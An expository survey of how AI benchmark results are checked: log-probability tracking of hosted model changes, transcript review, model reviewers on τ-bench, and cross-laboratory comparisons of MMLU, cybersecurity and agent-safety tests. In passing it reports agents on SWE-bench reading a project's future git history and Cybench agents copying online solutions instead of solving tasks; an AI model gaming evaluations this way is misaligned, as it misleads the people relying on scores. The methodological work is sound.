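Outside evaluators cannot see when a hosting company changes its servers, but they can test for it. In July 2025 or earlier, a group in France began sending the letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports more than four months of results.

For each request, the researchers recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely first tokens. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, because the servers process requests in varying groups and on different machines. So the researchers compared the average of 24 hourly readings with the average of the next 24. They flagged a change when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms.

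This is close to a Shewhart chart with very wide limits and a moving baseline. Chauvin and colleagues chose strict rules because they had no independent record of real changes, and they mention CUSUM charts as an alternative to explore. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, or almost one per model per year. They found none in the 19 OpenAI models they followed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give them details about earlier suspected changes, though Nebius said it made changes regularly.

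The monitoring also recorded a change that could break a harness. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 24 September 2025, requests for a single token began to fail for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many companies' models. The new minimum was 16 tokens, the same one that later caused Azure to reject every SecEval request. A harness with a lower limit could have worked one hour and failed the next, and a chart of failed requests would have signalled the change immediately.

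Only 23% of the models that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only the output. At temperature zero, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but for some prompts two words are almost exactly tied and either may appear. Even a small change to the model can break the tie, and one of the words then stops appearing. Chauvin and colleagues found such prompts by trying many short inputs three times each.

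They then checked 53 hosted models daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. A public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January, Together AI redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. An evaluator who kept using the old name would have tested the wrong model without seeing an error.

These tests are so sensitive that an alarm does not necessarily mean the benchmark score has changed. Tracking probabilities can detect a single step of additional training, which is far too little to affect most benchmark scores. An alarm is therefore a good reason to rerun a check standard, which can show whether the score has moved. Tracking probabilities can also miss a change that does not affect the first word of an answer, such as a setting that makes answers shorter.

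They are also cheap. Tracking probabilities hourly would cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices. DailyBench ran a version of the HELM Lite benchmark on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company could easily afford that, but a volunteer may not want to pay it indefinitely.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) presents Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA control charts as ways to monitor medical AI systems in use. There seems to be no well-known example of an evaluation team publishing such charts for its own harness, although some may keep them privately. Leaderboards that publish dated scores could add the rates of unparseable, truncated and errored responses for a fixed check standard, so that readers could draw the charts themselves.

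## Transcript review and comparison between laboratories

Evaluators usually found the faults described in earlier sections because somebody doubted a number, failed to reproduce a result or read what the model had written. They found few with check standards, gauge studies or control charts.

### How the known faults came to light

| What prompted the search | What it led to |
|---|---|
| Strong models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP | A stop sequence that cut off decimals, and faulty number matching |
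| Models never chose the "unknown" option | Prompts without answer options in Gringras's side test |
| Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench did not match the public leaderboard | Memory limits that killed containers |
| An outside researcher got a much higher score on CORE-Bench | A grader that rejected eight good answers |
| Repeated judgments shared one response identifier | A cache that replayed a judge's replies |
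| Users complained about worse answers | Three faults in the servers that run Claude |

The CORE-Bench errors came to light because Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic repeated the test. The Princeton team then spent three days validating the results, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Anthropic had an obvious reason to question a low score for its own model, but a developer has much less reason to question a score that is too high.

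*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects more cases from published evaluations. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks had understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On a cybersecurity test, the research organisation Transluce raised performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Other transcripts revealed scores that were too high. On SWE-bench, agents could look up a project's future state in its git history instead of working out the repair.

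These incidents are a biased sample. Faults that routine checks catch before publication usually go unreported, and absurd scores attract attention that plausible wrong scores do not. The incidents therefore show that people can find serious faults by doubting results and reading carefully, but not that this finds more faults than routine checks would.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Reviewers cannot tell that a prompt lacked its answer options if the transcript begins with the model's first response. Kirgis and colleagues divide the record into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs include the task, the tools and every layer of instructions, which may come separately from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider. The execution is the sequence of actions and results. The outputs include the final answer and the grader's input, criteria and verdict.

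By reading the transcript of each failed trial, a reviewer can check whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic does this regularly and does not accept a score until someone has read some of the transcripts. It advises checking any task that a leading model never passes in many trials, because a 0% pass rate usually means the task is broken. Reviewers should read some successes as well as failures.

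Deciding what question to investigate before reading the transcripts also helps. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) makes this its first step. Its example is a quality check on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The check was meant to find out whether the evaluation had worked as intended.

### How many transcripts to read

Someone has to read about 300 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of encountering a fault that affects 1% of trials, by the same rule as for known cases. Reading 300 one-line answers is easy, but an agent's transcript can run to thousands of steps.

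Evaluators often set a percentage to read instead. If reviewers read a random share s of all transcripts, and a fault affects m of them, the chance of seeing at least one affected transcript is roughly

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

In a joint test by the Singapore and Korea AI safety institutes, people reviewed 10% of the transcripts. Each institute had run 360 trials, testing three models ten times on each of 12 scenarios. The table shows what a random 10% sample would probably include.

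| Affected transcripts | Chance that a 10% sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 30 | 96% |

A fault that spoils all ten runs of one scenario with one model would therefore be missing from the sample about a third of the time. Taking one transcript from each of the 36 combinations of scenario and model would be certain to include such a fault, and it requires no extra reading because it is also 10% of the total. The advantage is smaller for faults that affect only some runs, and with either method the reader still has to recognise the fault.

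Searching every transcript for set phrases takes very little effort. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search on InterCode, a set of 79 hacking tasks that two agents attempted ten times each. The researchers looked for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout", and found signs of a faulty environment in 40% of one agent's failures and 13% of the other's. Both agents failed one task every time, and at least one of them could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Another task's prompt named a file `encrypt.txt` when the real file was `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

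A matching phrase does not prove that the environment caused the failure, since an agent may recover from a timeout and then fail for another reason. Nor does running out of tokens prove that the token limit caused a failure. In the same exercise, one agent used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling the limit hardly improved its success rate. The agent had been repeating itself, and it continued to do so with more tokens.

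### Models as reviewers

A language model can read far more transcripts than a person can. Kirgis and colleagues tested this approach on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, using results from 13 models. They first looked for tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and for tasks on which more capable agents did relatively worse. From these they developed a step-by-step rule for attributing failures to the benchmark. A failure counted as the benchmark's fault if the agent had followed the airline's policy and done what the customer reasonably wanted, and if the best explanation was the answer key, the database or an ambiguous instruction.

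GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied this rule to failed runs, and the researchers then checked each task themselves. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty: nine had answers that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The benchmark's usual measure is the share of tasks that an agent passes in all five trials. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%.

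The agents had earned almost nothing on the faulty half. Removing it raised their score from 20.8% of 50 tasks, equivalent to 10.4 tasks, to 40.0% of 25, or 10 tasks. This is partly because the search began with tasks that agents nearly always failed. Removing failed tasks raises the average even if the tasks were fair, so the new figure is only as reliable as the manual judgments about which tasks were faulty.

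Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their analysis that a team at Amazon had already reviewed the same tasks. The table compares the findings of that team and the two models with Kirgis and colleagues' list.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Share of flags on the researchers' list | Share of the 25 faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
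| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

The two human teams disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks, so neither list is a perfect standard. The models missed very few faulty tasks but flagged many sound ones. An evaluator who removed every task that GPT-5 flagged would have lost 12 sound tasks.

Critics of log analysis object that using models to check evaluations brings back the problem of unreliable judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising a specified behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than completing a long task, and that reading a transcript a few times costs less than running more trials. Their figures support using models to decide what people should read first, but not letting models remove tasks on their own.

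### Measuring the same object in several laboratories

Transcript review examines one harness from the inside. In an interlaboratory comparison, several laboratories measure the same object with their own equipment and study how far their results disagree. As in a gauge study, they don't need to know the true value. A metal weight may get scratched as it travels between laboratories, whereas evaluators can copy an open-weight model exactly. A hosted model, however, may change between one laboratory's run and the next.

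If one laboratory reports 70% and another reports 61%, the scores alone do not show which laboratory is wrong, but the two can narrow down the cause of the disagreement by exchanging stored transcripts and grading each other's.

| | Graded by laboratory 1 | Graded by laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs from laboratory 1 | 70% | 62% |
| Outputs from laboratory 2 | 69% | 61% |

Eight of the nine points come from the parser or the grader, because changing only the marking changes the score by eight points. The laboratories can then look up the answers they marked differently.

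### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. In 2023, users of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company ran eight models through three versions of the test: UC Berkeley's original code, Stanford's HELM, and the EleutherAI library that the leaderboard used. The table gives four of the results.

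| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon 40B ranked third with the first two versions and first with the EleutherAI library. The library lowered the scores of strong models and raised those of weak ones, so no fixed correction could convert one set of scores into another.

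The prompts differed slightly. The original code and HELM began with a line naming the subject, which the EleutherAI library left out, and the library added the word "Choices:" before the options. The scoring rules differed more. Take the earlier question about web ports, where the answer is "C. 443":

- The original code compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and marked the answer correct if C was the highest of the four. It ignored any other word, even one the model considered more likely.
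- HELM let the model write its most likely next token, which had to be C.
- The EleutherAI library compared the probabilities of the complete answers, such as "C. 443" and "B. 80".

Hugging Face compared whole implementations, so its results do not separate the effect of the prompt from that of the scoring rule. Scoring complete answers is probably the main cause of the difference in scores, since the prompts were so similar. Yet the original code and HELM also used different scoring rules, and their scores were within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models.

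All three rules are defensible, and each program worked as intended, but all three results were called "MMLU". A team that trained a perfect copy of LLaMA 65B, tested it with the EleutherAI library and got 48.8% could easily have concluded that its training had failed. Contributors to the library then rewrote its version to match the original, and Hugging Face began updating the leaderboard. This made the scores comparable with published ones, but did not establish that the original rule measures knowledge best.

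### Rerunning eight benchmarks under one set of rules

The cybersecurity audit tested the same idea on a larger scale. Berriche and colleagues ran their ten models through each benchmark's original procedure and then through their own harness, which standardised the nine settings wherever a benchmark's purpose allowed. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The exception, GPT-5.4, never moved more than one place.

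They compared whole rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one ranking is the reverse of the other. It was −0.47 for MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, and 0.03 for SecEval. On the other six benchmarks it ranged from 0.42 to 0.73. All four models specialised for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places on MMLU-CS, so a buyer who relied on the original ranking might have chosen one of them for an advantage that depended on the procedure.

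The choice of questions does not explain these shifts. When the researchers redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, every move of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples. However, ranks exaggerate some of the changes. When Gemma-4 rose seven places on SecEval, for example, a model it overtook could lose a place without any change in its own score.

Berriche and colleagues had to choose between reasonable alternatives, such as whether to give partial credit, so the new rankings are not necessarily the right ones. They present their harness as a tool for finding problems. Another laboratory would struggle to repeat the original procedures, because the documentation was insufficient for 44 of the 72 settings. If it filled those gaps with guesses, a different score could result from a faulty harness or just from a different guess.

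### Joint tests by government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government bodies that test AI. In its third joint exercise, participants from eight countries and the European Commission tested agents on data leaks, fraud and hacking. The network published the first results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so the models tested are no longer current.

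Singapore ran the main tests for data leaks and fraud in nine languages, and the other participants helped to mark the transcripts, so the exercise compared readers rather than harnesses. Seah and colleagues report that one judge model disagreed with the human verdict on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and another on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually more lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, for example, people counted the partial compliance as a failure, while some judge models passed it because the agent had not finished.

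People also disagreed with one another. Some annotators readily marked a difficult case as impossible to assess, while others forced a pass or a fail. The participants concluded that they should agree on ambiguous tasks before testing.

Singapore and Korea later built separate harnesses for the same 12 office and customer-service scenarios, six designed by each country. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports how often three unnamed models met every criterion for doing the task correctly.

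| Model | Singapore's scenarios, Singapore's harness | Singapore's scenarios, Korea's harness | Korea's scenarios, Singapore's harness | Korea's scenarios, Korea's harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 71.4% | 70.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 74.5% | 66.7% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 65.4% | 50.0% |

On Singapore's scenarios, Model B came first with one harness and last with the other. It succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore and 21 of 60 in Korea. If the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large only about 1% of the time. The safety results were more consistent, and Model B had the largest share of fully safe runs on both sets of scenarios with both harnesses.

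Part of the disagreement comes from which runs the institutes counted. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore's harness stopped eight of Model C's runs at a step limit, and the institutes left these out of the total. Korea's harness used a different limit and stopped none. Counting the eight as failures lowers Model C's score in Singapore from 65.4% to 56.7%, which removes more than half of the 15-point gap between the laboratories. Stopped runs cannot explain the gap for Model B on Singapore's scenarios, because neither harness stopped any there.

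The harnesses also differed in their tools and in how the agent communicated with a simulated customer, which was a language model. People who read the sample of transcripts found that the simulated customer sometimes invented details or began acting as the assistant. Either error can spoil a trial before the agent reaches the part the trial is meant to test. Baek and colleagues largely prevented the customer from inventing details by giving it more background information.

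Both institutes used the same judge model and criteria, so the judge is a less likely cause of the disagreement. For the same reason, their agreement about Model B's safety is weaker evidence than it would be with two unrelated judges.

### Comparing results that already exist

Laboratories can also compare results without running a joint test, provided the results are in a common format. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public collection that had more than 200,000 results by May 2026. It covers 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results converted from 31 reporting formats into one. When sources disagree, the collection keeps both results, as it does with the two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B.

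To test the approach, Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the new scores with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official record for Pythia, a family of open-weight models, contained only empty responses, all marked zero. When the same test was run locally, Pythia produced real responses with low scores. On a test of matching product descriptions, the two runs had no items in common, because the order of the data had changed and the same instructions selected different examples. On a third test, about 92% of the item scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary randomness.

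Comparing averages could easily have missed the empty responses, since a weak model might score zero on a hard test. It also would not have revealed the mismatched items.

Some disagreements come only from units. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, but one program averages over tokens while another averages over words. For Llama-2-7B, the same predictions give 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second. A reader comparing the two could think one copy of the model was damaged.

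The collection is less useful for comparing hosting companies, because 98% of entries do not identify the service. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of entries give the temperature, and the same share give the token limit. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that people can use the records to find a discrepancy but cannot always use them to explain it.

### Shared code and private transcripts

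Like gauge studies, comparisons between laboratories miss faults that all the harnesses share. The MMLU discrepancy was visible only because Meta had used different code from the leaderboard. But separate code takes more work and introduces faults of its own, so many evaluators reasonably prefer a shared library that more people have examined.

Access to transcripts is the other obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers to object that publishing them would expose trade secrets or private data and let future models learn the answers. The last risk is real, since agents on Cybench have found solutions in online write-ups and copied them. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. SWE-bench, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to release transcripts with their results.

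Even researchers who favour openness withhold some material. Berriche and colleagues released their code and added their scores and settings to the Every Eval Ever collection, but withheld the content of individual questions for ethical reasons. Another laboratory can tell from those records that its score differs, but not which answer the two harnesses first marked differently.
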